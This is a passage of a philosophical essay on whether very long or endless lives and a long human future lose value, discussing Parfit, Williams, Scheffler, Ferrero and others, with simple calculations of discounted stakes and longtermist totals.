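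Edelman makes an exception for normal forgetting, and Greene could say that a long life requires nothing more. But a very long life would involve far more forgetting. Someone of 80 has forgotten most of her days but can still roughly recount her life, whereas someone of 8,000 would have forgotten entire marriages and careers. Edelman is surely right that the older woman has lost something. It is harder to say whether she has lost so much that the young woman she once was has not survived, and the question may not have a yes-or-no answer.

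### Survival as a matter of degree

Derek Parfit (1973) observes in *Later selves and moral principles* that most people believe any future person must be either themselves or someone else. He spent much of his career arguing against this assumption. In *Personal identity*, Parfit (1971) argues that although identity is all-or-nothing in its logic, it is a matter of degree in its nature.

Psychological connectedness, which consists of the direct links of memory, intention and character between a person at two times, comes in degrees. Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* quotes a definition by Parfit, on which someone today has direct memory connections with someone twenty years ago if the person today can remember having some of the earlier person's experiences. An intention is also directly connected to the later act that carries it out. A person has many of these links to herself yesterday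 and far fewer to herself as a small child.

Connectedness cannot be identity. Suppose a woman of 120 remembers being 70, and at 70 she remembered being 20, but at 120 she remembers nothing of being 20. If direct memory made her the same person, she would be the same person at 120 as at 70, and at 70 as at 20, but not at 120 as at 20. That is impossible, because if A is B and B is C, then A is C. The usual solution is to use continuity instead, which requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections. The woman of 120 is continuous with the woman of 20 because each is strongly connected to the woman of 70.

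The philosopher David Lewis kept connectedness but gave up the assumption that a long life belongs to only one person. On his view, as Greene explains, the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years, might be many overlapping people. If two moments had to be within 150 years of each other to belong to the same person, one person could include Methuselah at both 300 and 400, but not at both 200 and 400.

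Parfit also argues that identity is not what people should care about when they hope to survive. In one thought experiment, surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. Parfit argues that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. But the man can't be identical to both, since they are two different people, so identity can't be what matters. Parfit thinks what matters is Relation R, which *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) describes as a combination of connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them.

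If this is right, Williams's identity condition treats a matter of degree as all or nothing. An immortal person's connection to her future self could be strong for the next few decades, weak after a few centuries and negligible after a few thousand years. Parfit (1971), in *On "The importance of self-identity"*, suggests that people may be justified in feeling indifferent to themselves at some other time if the connections between the two times are weak. They could also speak of earlier and later selves, as someone might say that it was a past self who fell in love.

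### How much people change in one lifetime

Nobody can measure how a character changes over 500 years, but there is some evidence about changes over 63 years. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) reports a follow-up of 1,208 people born in Scotland on one of six days in 1936. When they were about 14, their teachers had rated them from one to five on six characteristics. By 2012 many had died, emigrated or become untraceable. The researchers invited the remaining 635, and 174 took part at about 77. These participants rated themselves on the same characteristics and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The researchers excluded three people with dementia from the analysis.

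The table gives the correlations between the ratings at 14 and at 77. A correlation of 1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order at both ages, and 0 would mean that the early ratings did not predict the later ones. The last column comes from a statistical model that combines the two ratings made at 77 and is meant to remove the biases of each group of raters.

| Characteristic | Teacher and self | Teacher and acquaintance | Model estimate |
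|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Perseverance | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Stability of moods | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Originality | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Desire to excel | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.16 |

None of the simple correlations in the table is statistically significant. In the model, only the estimate for stability of moods is significant, though the one for conscientiousness comes close. Harris and colleagues conclude that over 63 years there is hardly any relationship at all.

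The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger. The study measured each characteristic with a single question, and different people rated the participants as teenagers and as pensioners. Even at 77, participants' ratings of themselves correlated with their acquaintances' ratings at only 0.26 to 0.48. The participants had also been brighter and more dependable than average as children, and correlations are harder to detect among similar people. We also can't safely assume that people keep changing at the same rate. Much of the change may have happened soon after 14, because an earlier study that Harris and colleagues cite followed middle-aged men for 30 years, to an average age of 77, and found correlations of 0.28 to 0.74.

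Correlations like these also compare people with one another, so if everybody became more conscientious by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect even though everybody had changed. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to that sort of change. It uses surveys of 166,971 people in four countries to estimate that between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations and average conscientiousness rises by 0.48. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another.) These changes are larger than most people expect, but no bigger than the differences one would find between two neighbours.

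Neither study measured connectedness. A woman of 77 may be far more confident than she was at 14 and still remember her school, love her sister and keep a promise she made as a girl. But the Scottish results do challenge the idea that survival requires a constant character. Nobody doubts that the pensioners were once those pupils, and a girl of 14 has good reason to want to reach 77 even if her teacher's description of her will no longer fit. Williams would have to say that character means something deeper than these six traits, or accept that people can survive a good deal of change.

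### A stake that fades

Suppose that connectedness is what matters and that it fades steadily. Then a person's stake in her future, meaning how much reason she has now to care about a later year for her own sake, should fade with it. Imagine that it halves every 50 years, and that every year of her life is equally good. A year that is t years away counts for 2^(−t/50) of a full year, so her total stake in the next T years is:

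S(T) = (50 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/50))

As T grows, the second bracket approaches 1 and the total approaches 50 / ln 2, or about 72 full years. The next 50 years account for half of that total. As she counts it now, she loses less than a month if she lives another 500 years instead of forever, and about 36 minutes if she lives another 1,000. But the well-being she actually experiences grows in proportion to the years she lives, and in an endless life it has no limit.

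The 50-year halving time is invented, and we can't get a real one from the personality studies, because a correlation between two sets of ratings doesn't measure how much of a person's connectedness remains. A different halving time would only move the ceiling. If it were 500 years, for example, the ceiling would be about 720 full years. But there is a ceiling only if the stake fades fast enough. If it fell to a half after 50 years, a third after 100, a quarter after 150 and so on, the total would pass 150 full years within a millennium and keep growing without limit, though very slowly. And if the woman kept a few central projects, as Thompson suggests, her stake might never drop below, for example, 5%. Every further thousand years would then be worth at least another 50 full years to her now.

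Someone who relies on continuity rejects the discount. Each day of the woman's life is strongly connected to the next, and continuity doesn't depend on how long that chain of connections is, so she is as continuous with herself in 10,000 years as with herself next week. On this view, every future year she reaches is fully hers, and an endless good life has infinite value to her now.

This has some merit. If the woman's stake in her future halves every 50 years, a year three centuries away counts for 1/64 as much as a year now. She should therefore accept an hour of agony in 300 years to avoid a minute of it today, which looks imprudent. But relying on continuity alone also has an odd result. If the novelist turned into the accountant slowly enough, over several centuries, she would have as much reason to look forward to the accountant's life as to her own next year, even though she would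 care about nothing in the accountant's life.

Parfit held that connectedness and continuity both give people reasons to care about their own futures, and this mixed view seems more plausible than one based on either relation alone. It also removes the limit on how much a longer life can be worth to the woman now. If continuity alone guarantees even 1% of a full stake, a long enough life will be worth more to her now than any given amount.

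Even if the stake does fade to nothing, the longtermist sum does not change. The 72 years measure what the future is worth to the woman today. In 500 years she will again have a stake of 72 full years in her future, and the years she now discounts almost to zero will be as good as this one. A sum that counts everyone's well-being equally gives those years their full value, whether they belong to her or to somebody she has gradually become.

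Prioritarians give less weight to gains in a life that has already gone very well. If the later centuries of a very long life are only weakly connected to the earlier ones, a prioritarian could reasonably treat them more like a new person's life and give them more weight. This fading of connection might even raise the total.

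## Whether valuing things requires that life ends

Williams thinks an immortal woman would eventually run out of things to live for. Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife*, argues that immortality would also undermine her confidence that anything is worth caring about. He thinks so much of what people value depends on having limited time that a life without death would not be a human life. In his view, people who wish to live forever are confused, because they usually imagine their present lives with more time added.

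*Fear, Death, and Confidence* holds that we could not stay confident in the value of what we do if we never died, but that it is still reasonable to fear death. It doesn't conclude that people should face death calmly.

### Stages, danger and choice

Scheffler starts from the idea that what people can hope for, and what counts as doing well, depend on where they are between birth and old age. Learning to read is an achievement for a child of six but not for most adults of forty. As Oskam and Buben report, Scheffler thinks a life without temporal boundaries is no more a life than a circle without a circumference is a circle.

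People spend much of their lives pursuing health and safety and avoiding illness, injury and danger. Scheffler thinks these ideas get much of their content from the knowledge that we could die at any moment and certainly will die one day.

Scheffler's last consideration is choice. Someone who spends a decade on one thing gives up something else, so people have to work out what is worth doing. Without this pressure, he says, it is unclear how far ideas of value would guide us at all.

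The point about stages is the weakest. The 2015 IEET essay suggests that an endless life could still have finite stages. A woman could spend ten years as an apprentice glassblower and forty as a master, then start as a beginner at something else. Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, adds that a story can make sense without ending, much as a piece of music can resolve one harmony after another and keep going. An immortal woman would miss the satisfactions specific to old age, but she would not lose every kind of achievement.

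Danger and choice are harder to answer, and arguments based on them often run three claims together:

- Scarcity heightens value. People care more about something when they have little of it left.
- Nothing would matter without scarcity.
- Only death can make time scarce in the way that valuing requires.

Trisel (2015), in *Does Death Give Meaning to Life?*, quotes a similar complaint by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected in 1981 that people assume meaning requires some limit and that the limit must be in time. Someone could accept that scarcity makes life better, or even that nothing matters without it, and still think an immortal life could contain enough scarcity.

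### Lives that cannot end and lives that need not end

According to Oskam and Buben, Scheffler says in a footnote that he is considering only two possibilities: a person dies, or she necessarily lives forever and is never at any risk of death. His argument therefore concerns a life that cannot end, rather than one that could end but doesn't have to.

A woman who does not age but runs the same small risk of a fatal accident every year is practically certain to die eventually, although there is no age by which she must. With Austad's average of 5,775 years ahead of her, she has an 84% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years, an 18% chance of surviving 10,000, and about a one in 33 million chance of surviving 100,000. But if she becomes better at avoiding danger, and her yearly risk halves every century, her chance of never dying is about 97%.

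Both versions of this woman face danger. Ferrero points out that a person who might live forever has more to lose by dying than we do, and that her survival would be partly an achievement. Scheffler's argument about danger therefore doesn't apply to her. His argument about choice might still partly apply, because she has far more time than we do and can put off many more things.

### How time can be scarce without death

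Oskam and Buben note that Scheffler admits, in a footnote, that immortality would not remove every kind of temporal scarcity. Ferrero argues that the scarcity that remains could be enough for us to value things.

On Ferrero's account, deliberation depends on a scarcity of opportunities. Opportunities are scarce when choosing one thing permanently rules out another that nothing else can replace. An immortal father who takes a job abroad can move home a century later, but he will have missed his child's first steps for good.

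The opposite of this scarcity is abundance, where every option can be replaced or will recur, mistakes and delays do no harm, and there is time for everything. Ferrero agrees with Scheffler that someone in this position would have little to deliberate about. But a mortal could be in it too. A prisoner with two books and fifty years to read them has more than enough time, even though that time is finite.

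Some philosophers assume that endless time must bring abundance because everything possible eventually happens. Ferrero finds this assumption in a line by the writer Jorge Luis Borges, "in an infinite period of time, all things happen to all men", and objects that nobody has given an argument for it. It doesn't follow from time being infinite. Someone who counts 2, 4, 6 and so on forever will never reach 7. An endless life could include every combination of events, but some possibilities could also pass and never return.

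Ferrero claims only that we can conceive of such a life. Our universe may not allow it, and it might not be worth living, since a person can face one irreversible choice after another and find all the options bad.

Greene suggests that immortals might still face scarcity because of what they care about. The philosopher Richard Wollheim thought immortals would stop asking whether to do one thing or another and ask only which to do first, so weather reports would become immensely important to them. Greene replies that this overlooks near bias, the preference for having good things sooner. An immortal who gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years away would make decisions much like someone who expected to live another thousand years.

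Near bias would also help with what the economist Tjalling Koopmans called the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. An immortal whose savings keep growing, and who doesn't mind when she spends them, always does better by waiting another year, so she never spends anything. She would stop waiting if she had a strong enough preference for spending sooner.

But near bias is a poor substitute for a deadline. A mortal's thousand years run down, whereas the immortal always has another thousand ahead of her. Her impatience gives her a reason to begin a novel today, but if she doesn't begin, she hasn't lost the chance to write it. Ferrero's irreversible choices do involve permanent loss, so they come closer to what Scheffler thinks we need. (Near bias about one's own pleasures is also compatible with the longtermist view that, morally, well-being counts the same whenever it occurs.)

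Greene also imagines someone who lives an ordinary life and then, instead of dying, enters a machine that gives her constant pleasure forever. If what she does outside the machine matters more, she has the same reason as a mortal not to put it off. It is hard to see why endless pleasure afterwards would make her earlier marriage or career worthless when death would not.

These examples count heavily against the claim that only death can create the scarcity. Scheffler could reply that people formed their values knowing they would die, so we can't assume those values would survive without death. He may be right about how the values arose, but people often keep valuing things after the cause is gone. A girl may come to love reading because her family has no television, and still love it after they buy one. Greene also quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care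 intensely about their parents' attention and learning new skills, though they hardly understand that they will die.

### Death as a technical problem

Papademas (2026), in *Mortality, Meaning, and the End of Philosophy*, extends the argument to lives that need not end. He thinks technology could undermine meaning without abolishing death completely. Once people regard death as a technical obstacle rather than an unavoidable limit, he argues, their lives have already lost much of what gave them urgency and direction. He compares life to a party, an analogy he credits to Scheffler. Guests dance because they know when the party ends, and if it never ended they could always come tomorrow.

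Papademas also thinks that immortality would distort people's attitudes to risk. Someone who could live forever but could still be killed might refuse to take any risks, because she would have an infinite future to lose. Someone whom technology could always restore might become reckless. Either way, he argues, courage and self-sacrifice would no longer mean what they do now.

The first of these worries fits badly with the rest of his case. A woman would be terrified of losing her future only if she valued it greatly, and she would not value it greatly if endless time had made her life insignificant. A firefighter who risks five thousand years of life to save a child makes a greater sacrifice than one who risks forty. Fewer people might be willing to take that risk, which would be a serious social problem, but the act would still be meaningful.

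Papademas considers the reply that immortals could divide their lives into chapters, each with its own aims and its own ending. He objects that this would only artificially recreate the limits that mortality provides. That may be true, but if limits within a life can serve the same purpose, the life itself does not have to end. He also accepts that immortals might still find satisfaction and pursue worthwhile projects, but he expects them to lose the present structure of meaning, including the hope of leaving something to people who will outlive them. That would be a real change, but it does not follow that their lives would be worse.

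He also concludes that ending death would end philosophy as people have historically understood it, since Socrates described philosophy as practice for dying. But Socrates says this in Plato's *Phaedo*, where he also argues that the soul is immortal. Socrates evidently did not think that taking philosophy seriously required him to expect his own existence to end.

### Goods that do not need a deadline

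Some things would matter even if opportunities never ran short. Ferrero observes that pain is bad while it lasts, whatever happens afterwards, and that a friend's betrayal is a loss even if the friend later makes up for it. People who could never die would therefore still have reasons to comfort and help one another.

If pain can be bad for someone who will never die, pleasure can presumably be good for them too. Scheffler says it is not trivial to assume that immortals would feel either. Greene replies that this doubt makes sense only if their brains would have to work very differently from ours.

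Without scarcity, friendship would lose something valuable but keep a good deal of its value. When a busy friend spends an evening with us, we value it partly because she has given up something else. If she had given up nothing, we would learn less from the evening about how much she cares. Ferrero thinks that friendship and love reach their fullest expression only among people who help one another cope with scarcity. But we also enjoy a friend's jokes and conversation, whatever else she could have been doing. Whether friendship could stay rewarding forever depends on whether we would eventually get bored, rather than on whether our time is limited.

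People need scarcity to set priorities, but not to value things, so the claim that nothing would matter without scarcity is too strong. A woman with unlimited time for both her cello and her garden never has to decide which she loves more, but she can still love both. For a classical utilitarian, the loss of difficult choices would not by itself reduce the longtermist sum.

### How much scarcity adds

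The claim that scarcity heightens value holds only as a tendency. Matteson, Chu and Carstensen (2022), in *Time Horizons Versus Time Savoring*, surveyed 1,384 people aged 18 to 96 with a scale designed to measure how much more people value time as it becomes limited. Scores rose with age and partly accounted for the link between age and greater well-being. But the correlation with age was only 0.23, so age explained about 5% of the variation in scores. Matteson and colleagues also note that people who see a long future ahead often report better well-being than people who don't.

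Other findings are just as mixed. According to *Current Progress and Future Directions for Theory and Research on Savoring*, thinking about the end of a good experience can make people enjoy it more or make them sad, and reminders of death can draw attention to pleasant things or dull people's reactions to them.

Trisel suspects that most people would lead more meaningful lives if they knew the exact date of their death. Not knowing it helps them live as though they will never die. He thinks a deadline can get people to act, but they can't learn from it what is worth doing. Einstein said his only motive for scientific work was a longing to understand nature's secrets, and he did not mention running out of time.

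Even a large effect would not show that shorter lives contain more value. Suppose each summer is worth 10 to someone with ten summers left, but would be worth only 6 if they had a hundred left. The ten summers are worth 100 in total and the hundred are worth 600. For the longer life to be no better, the value of each summer would have to fall to 1 or less, a tenth of what it was, and none of this research suggests a fall that steep.

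The effect matters even less if the long future consists of many ordinary lives, because each person will have as much reason to hurry as people do today. Scheffler himself thinks we need to die, and other people need to live on after us, for us to lead lives rich in value.

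## From one endless life to a succession of people

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on extinction risk, notes that overlapping generations of mortal people can make the human species look immortal. In the paper's model, the risk of dying makes people impatient. Having children can partly offset this effect, but nothing offsets the effect of the risk that everyone will die.

If humankind resembles an immortal person, the arguments against immortality might apply to it too. It might run out of things worth doing, or change until nobody today would recognise it. The main reason to doubt this is that humankind continues through new people replacing those who die.

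### New people

Williams's boredom argument concerns one person who has already had every experience that suits her character. A succession of people doesn't share a single character. Someone born in half a million years will find her first friendship and the first music she hears as new as a child does today. Her tastes will differ from her grandmother's, so she may love what her grandmother found dull.

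Williams's immortals neither learn nor forget anything, but in a world with births and deaths, every newborn has everything to learn and every death removes a lifetime of memories. Greene's immortals can keep enjoying the same restaurant only if their memories fade. A succession of mortals can keep enjoying it without forgetting, because new people replace the earlier diners.

Williams's identity and aims conditions also no longer apply. Nobody expects to be the person born in half a million years, and her life can go well even if she shares none of our aims.

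The boredom argument may even favour new people. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, suggests that some people might prefer a long line of future generations to an indefinitely long life for those now alive, because they think a very long life would become tedious. He says that if goods lose value when one generation keeps enjoying them, getting the most value would require new generations to replace existing ones from time to time.

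### Fewer long lives or more short ones

MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, compares two worlds with the same constant population. Everyone lives for 80 years in World A and 100 years in World B, in equally good health. Suppose each world has ten billion people. Over 500 years, World A has 62.5 billion births and World B has 50 billion, but both contain five trillion years of life. If every year of life is equally good, the longtermist sum is the same for both.

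MacLean prefers World A. He thinks newcomers improve most things, including a culture's music and food, and he compares the two worlds to universities with and without a retirement age. He also denies that the extra twenty years in World B make people's lives more valuable, even if they enjoy them. If Aunt Tillie and Uncle Joe both had full and happy lives, nobody would judge hers better because she lived six years longer, just as finding another Rembrandt self-portrait does not make Rembrandt a greater painter. Late work can add value, as Manet's last flower paintings did, but MacLean thinks this is because of the qualities of the paintings themselves, and that few people achieve anything similar in their last years.

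If each full life counted equally, however long it lasted beyond 80, World A would produce 25% more value than World B. MacLean does not go that far, and says he is not defending a view about how best to divide well-being among lives. The philosopher John Broome, by contrast, thinks it is usually better to continue a life than to replace it, since we would rather save a baby than let her die and have her parents replace her with another. But he is unsure whether giving a 100-year-old another hundred years would be better than having a new person live for a hundred years.

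MacLean's argument for bringing in new people is fairly weak. If people take 20 years to grow up, a quarter of World A's population is growing up at any time, compared with a fifth of World B's, and World A has to teach every skill more often. He may still be right that a life adds less value once someone has realised her potential and finished her main projects. But this happens separately in each life, so a child born tomorrow has all of her potential left, however many people have already realised theirs. Even if extra years add less and less value to one life, we need a further reason to think that extra people add less and less value to the world.

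MacLean, who does not share Williams's fear of boredom, worries instead that immortals would have nobody to leave anything to. People build cathedrals and protect forests partly for those who will come later. If everyone now alive lived forever and no new people came after them, these projects would lose that part of their value.

### The collective afterlife

Scheffler gives this dependence on later people much more weight. In *The Afterlife* (2012), he uses "afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death, often called the collective afterlife. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this just because they would not be there to see it.

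The asteroid would also kill their friends and children, and that alone might explain the horror. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Infertility kills no one, but the people now alive will be the last. Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of the things they do. A cure for cancer might come too late to help anyone, a novelist would soon have no readers, and a tradition would have nobody to carry it on. James's characters lose interest even in sex, and her narrator finds little pleasure in food or music, though Scheffler is less sure that real people would react this way.

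Everyone now alive will also be dead before long, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. His argument against immortality therefore doesn't count against a long human future. He thinks endless life would undermine a person's values, but that the continuation of humankind helps to sustain them.

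Hiller objects that people in the infertile world face two losses at once, since they will die and nobody will replace them. He compares them to a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If the apples rot, she can live on the oranges, but if the oranges then rot too, she dies. This doesn't show that the oranges mattered more, because she could have lived on the apples if the oranges had rotted first. To find out what people value more, we would have to ask whether they would accept having no successors if everyone now alive could live on indefinitely. Hiller suspects that most people would.

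He may be right, and that would undermine Scheffler's claim that strangers matter more to us than we ourselves do. But it would not undermine the afterlife conjecture, which concerns people who will die whatever happens. Hiller also raises a doubt about the conjecture. In the novel, society breaks down partly because people hoard goods for their old age, knowing that no younger generation will look after them, so their despair may be less about humankind than it seems.

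Philosophers also disagree about why the end of humankind would matter so much to people. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, thinks it would matter because people are attached to humanity's future, rather than because they contribute to it.

Scheffler remarks that few people who heard about the asteroid would "do the sums", weighing the end of all joy against the end of all torture. Longtermists do something very similar. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, argues that people who think this way have reasons at least as strong as Scheffler's for wanting humankind to survive. If environmental damage meant that future people would have lives barely worth living, anyone deciding whether to create them would have to consider how badly they would fare.

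Cholbi describes someone who values only experiences, doesn't see her life as a story, and doesn't care whether later people share her values. She can still hope that humankind lasts, because more good things may happen if it does. She sees time only as the medium in which they happen, and each part of it matters equally to her. Because she doesn't think of humankind's future as a story, which can go on too long, her only reason to want it to end would be that she expects the lives in it to be bad.

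### How many generations are enough

If life is valuable now only because people will live valuable lives later, it is hard to see where the value comes from. The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book in Boston Review in 2014, compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays its early investors with later investors' money. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that people can live valuable lives only if some later people do too.
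2. Humankind will end one day, so there will be a last generation.
3. Nobody will follow the last generation, so its members will not live valuable lives.
4. The same is then true of the generation before them, and so on back to the first humans.

Scheffler says only that humankind needs a future, so the lack of one would spoil life only for the last generation. Johnston doubts that anyone can stop there, because a future in which people did nothing but take part in reality shows would be about as demoralising as no future at all. He avoids the conclusion by rejecting the first step. Eating, talking to friends, making love and listening to music bring a joy that does not depend on what happens later, and many lives have already been full of it.

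The value of a life could also depend partly on later people. Suppose that a generation's lives are worth 60 in themselves, plus 40% of whatever the next generation's lives are worth. The last generation gets 60, the one before it 84, the one before that 93.6, and earlier generations soon come close to 100. Compared with a value of 100 for every generation, the total shortfall is about 67, less than the value of one ordinary generation, whether humankind lasts for a thousand generations or a billion. In Johnston's Ponzi scheme, lives are worth nothing in themselves, so the 60 becomes 0.

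In this example the fifth generation from the end already gets 99% of the full value. That fits Heyd's argument in *The End of Humanity* (2023) that the meaning of our lives does not depend on people existing beyond a few generations. Extinction in a million years would not make what we do now meaningless. This seems right, but then the afterlife conjecture supports much less concern for the far future than one might expect. Johnston notes that, for purely self-regarding reasons, people might accept horrible global warming if it came late enough. To protect humankind beyond that point, they would need to care about distant people for those people's own sake.

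Heyd would not count future lives to make up the difference. He holds that all value depends on the existence of people who value things, so it makes no sense to ask how good or bad the world would be without them. If he is right, the longtermist sum is mistaken in principle. But his objection does not depend on extra time adding less and less value, since it applies as much to the loss of one future generation as to a billion.

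### Using up discoveries

New people start out knowing nothing, but they inherit the records of earlier generations. This is the best reason to think that humankind might come to resemble a bored immortal. A student can still be thrilled to understand the structure of DNA, but she can't discover it again unless every record of it disappears. If the number of fundamental truths is finite, a civilisation that keeps good records will eventually leave its scientists with little to discover. Composers might have a similar problem if everything they could think of were already in the archive.

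A civilisation could avoid this by losing its records, but then it would face a version of Williams's worry about identity. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick in which each generation starts from scratch, unaware that any came before. Frick thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. Such a civilisation would be like Williams's person who lives one life after another and remembers none of them.

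Real civilisations keep some things and lose others, and most people know very little of what their civilisation has kept. A library can make a novel seem stale only to someone who has read others like it. Teenagers know that billions of people have fallen in love before them, and it doesn't put them off. So shared records mainly threaten the value of being first, which few people have ever enjoyed. (Whether the world gains less from a good it already contains many times over is a separate question, since that could be true even if nobody were bored.)

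Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the idea that extinction would be bad partly because humankind has not finished what it started. Some shared projects have a goal that people can make progress towards. Science, for example, aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Knutzen assumes that art has no such goal, and recalls that Picasso reportedly said after visiting the Lascaux caves that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It can be valuable to keep making art even though there is nothing to complete. Knutzen calls the value of continuing a project perpetuation-value, and the value of completing it, or getting closer to completing it, progress-value.

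Scheffler's view is mainly about preserving what people already care about, and Knutzen points out that it would allow culture to stand still indefinitely. Well-being can also accumulate without limit. Progress-value is different, because a project with a goal can come to an end. Knutzen imagines that in a million years humankind reaches a point where no further significant cultural development is possible. People still have friends, make art and marvel at quantum physics, and their lives may be full of meaning. But if they have no valuable shared project left to finish, unfinished business would no longer be a reason to think extinction bad.

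Humankind might have a long future with little cultural achievement, or a shorter one in which it reaches its full cultural potential, with the same average well-being in both. The longer future contains more total well-being, but Knutzen thinks the shorter one is more meaningful and that this gives us at least some reason to choose it.

One might object that achievements are pointless if they make nobody's life better. To illustrate this objection, Knutzen compares them to a chain of people holding lights that form a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody sees it. Knutzen replies that science differs from the lights because understanding nature is valuable in itself and because taking part gives meaning to people's lives. That is plausible, but a welfarist could accept the point about meaning and count that meaning as part of well-being.

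Knutzen's view would limit the value of survival only if progress were all that mattered, which Knutzen does not believe. Knutzen thinks the loss of future well-being is probably part of what makes extinction bad, and offers unfinished business as a further reason. Adding a limited value to an unlimited one leaves the total unlimited. If completing science were worth as much as a billion good lives, that would be 0.001% of the 100 trillion lives in the most cautious longtermist scenario.

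The business may also never be finished, because Knutzen allows people to add new projects and nothing guarantees that they will stop. Even if each project has an end, that does not limit how many worthwhile projects people can begin.

### Whether distant successors are still us

Over a million years, people's descendants could change more than Elina ever did. Whether humankind would have survived those changes depends on what "humankind" means. Finneron-Burns tests the obvious definition, all living members of *Homo sapiens*, with several cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can survive but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human life is wretched. The species still exists in all three cases, but she thinks most people would say that humanity had ended.

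If humanity consists of abilities and achievements rather than a species, it could continue without any humans, for example if people had copied their minds onto computers. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord accept something like this view. Ord uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. Finneron-Burns rejects the view, and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She borrows a distinction from Williams to explain why bodies might matter. From the point of view of the universe it may make no difference which species does science, but it matters to us, because we feel kinship with our own kind. On her account, a future of flourishing machines without humans would be no better than extinction.

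These cases rank differently in an impersonal sum. If well-being is happiness, the virus does not lower the total as long as its victims stay as happy as before. The last man and woman add a little if their lives are good. The world of wretched lives has a total below zero, so extinction would be better. The copied minds count in full if they are conscious and happy. Derek Shiller, another philosopher whom Finneron-Burns discusses, concludes that if artificial minds would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

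Many people will find that conclusion repellent, and it may show that well-being is not all that matters. But the kinship Finneron-Burns appeals to is a reason for us to care about certain beings, much like a person's stake in her own future. That kinship might weaken as our descendants change, and it might disappear over the billions of years in the larger longtermist scenarios. Our descendants' lives could still be as good for them as ours are for us, and the longtermist sum would count those lives in full.

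### Putting boredom into the sum

An essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, tries to calculate how much a boring future would cost. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom* scores each life for pleasure (H) and meaning (M), and combines the two scores with weights. If the weights add up to 1, the results imply this formula:

U = 0.4H + 0.6M

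A life in a world like the present one scores 0.58. In the boring future, technology has removed nearly all pain, so H is 0.95, but hardly anything has meaning, so M is 0.05. A life there scores 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41, a loss of 0.17 per life. The essay assumes that ten billion people are alive at any time for 100,000 years, and multiplies these numbers to get 10¹⁵ future lives. The total loss is 1.7 × 10¹⁴ units.

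But ten billion people times 100,000 years gives 10¹⁵ years of life, not 10¹⁵ lives. If each person lives for 80 years, there are 12.5 trillion lives and the loss is about 2.1 trillion units. The original figure would be correct if the scores applied to each year instead of each life. Either way, the future loses about 29% of its value.

That percentage is the same for any number of lives, so if humankind lasts twice as long, the boring future and the better one are both worth twice as much. The average life is worse in the boring future, but additional lives aren't worth less than earlier ones. A longtermist could accept all the essay's numbers and care just as much about the far future, but put more effort into what life will be like. If extinction has a value of zero, preventing a certain slide into this boring future is worth as much as removing a 29% chance of immediate extinction. The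 essay concludes that longtermists should protect purpose and striving as well as relieve pain.

Boredom could limit the total only if later lives kept getting worse. Suppose the average value of a life fell by 1% every thousand years. A future of 100,000 years would then be worth about 63 times as much as its first thousand years, a future of a million years about 100 times as much, and a future of a billion years barely more.

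The essay gives no reason to expect an endless decline, and running out of discoveries would not be enough to cause one. It might remove the excitement of being first and perhaps much of the interest of science, but children would still make friends and people would still enjoy their dinner. If these things kept the score from falling below 0.2, every further century would add about a third as much as a century does now, and the total would keep growing in proportion to time.

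## Whether the value of a life is the sum of its moments

If every further century adds even a third as much value as a century does now, a dull civilisation that lasts long enough will be worth more than a brilliant one that ends sooner. This assumes that value adds up over time, so that enough of a small good exceeds any fixed amount of a large one. The assumption is easiest to test within a single life, where choosing between a long, dull life and a short, brilliant one doesn't affect how many people exist.

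### The oyster and the composer

In a book published posthumously in 1927, the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a creature with very little consciousness, whose pleasures only just exceed its pains. He compared this oyster-like life with a million years of rich human life. McTaggart held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, rejects this. He instead compares a human life of about 85 or 90 years with the life of an oyster that feels no pain at all.

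The philosopher Roger Crisp illustrated the puzzle in 1997 with a story, quoted in the blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, about a soul in heaven who can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and popularity, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of a very drunk person floating in a warm bath. The soul asks for Haydn's life, but an angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

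Suppose an excellent human life lasts a century and contains 1,000 units of well-being a year, or 100,000 in total. An oyster with 0.01 units a year reaches the same total after ten million years. After ten trillion years, the longest duration in the longtermist scenarios, its total is a million times the human's. Boredom doesn't reduce the oyster's total, because the oyster enjoys its last day as much as its first.

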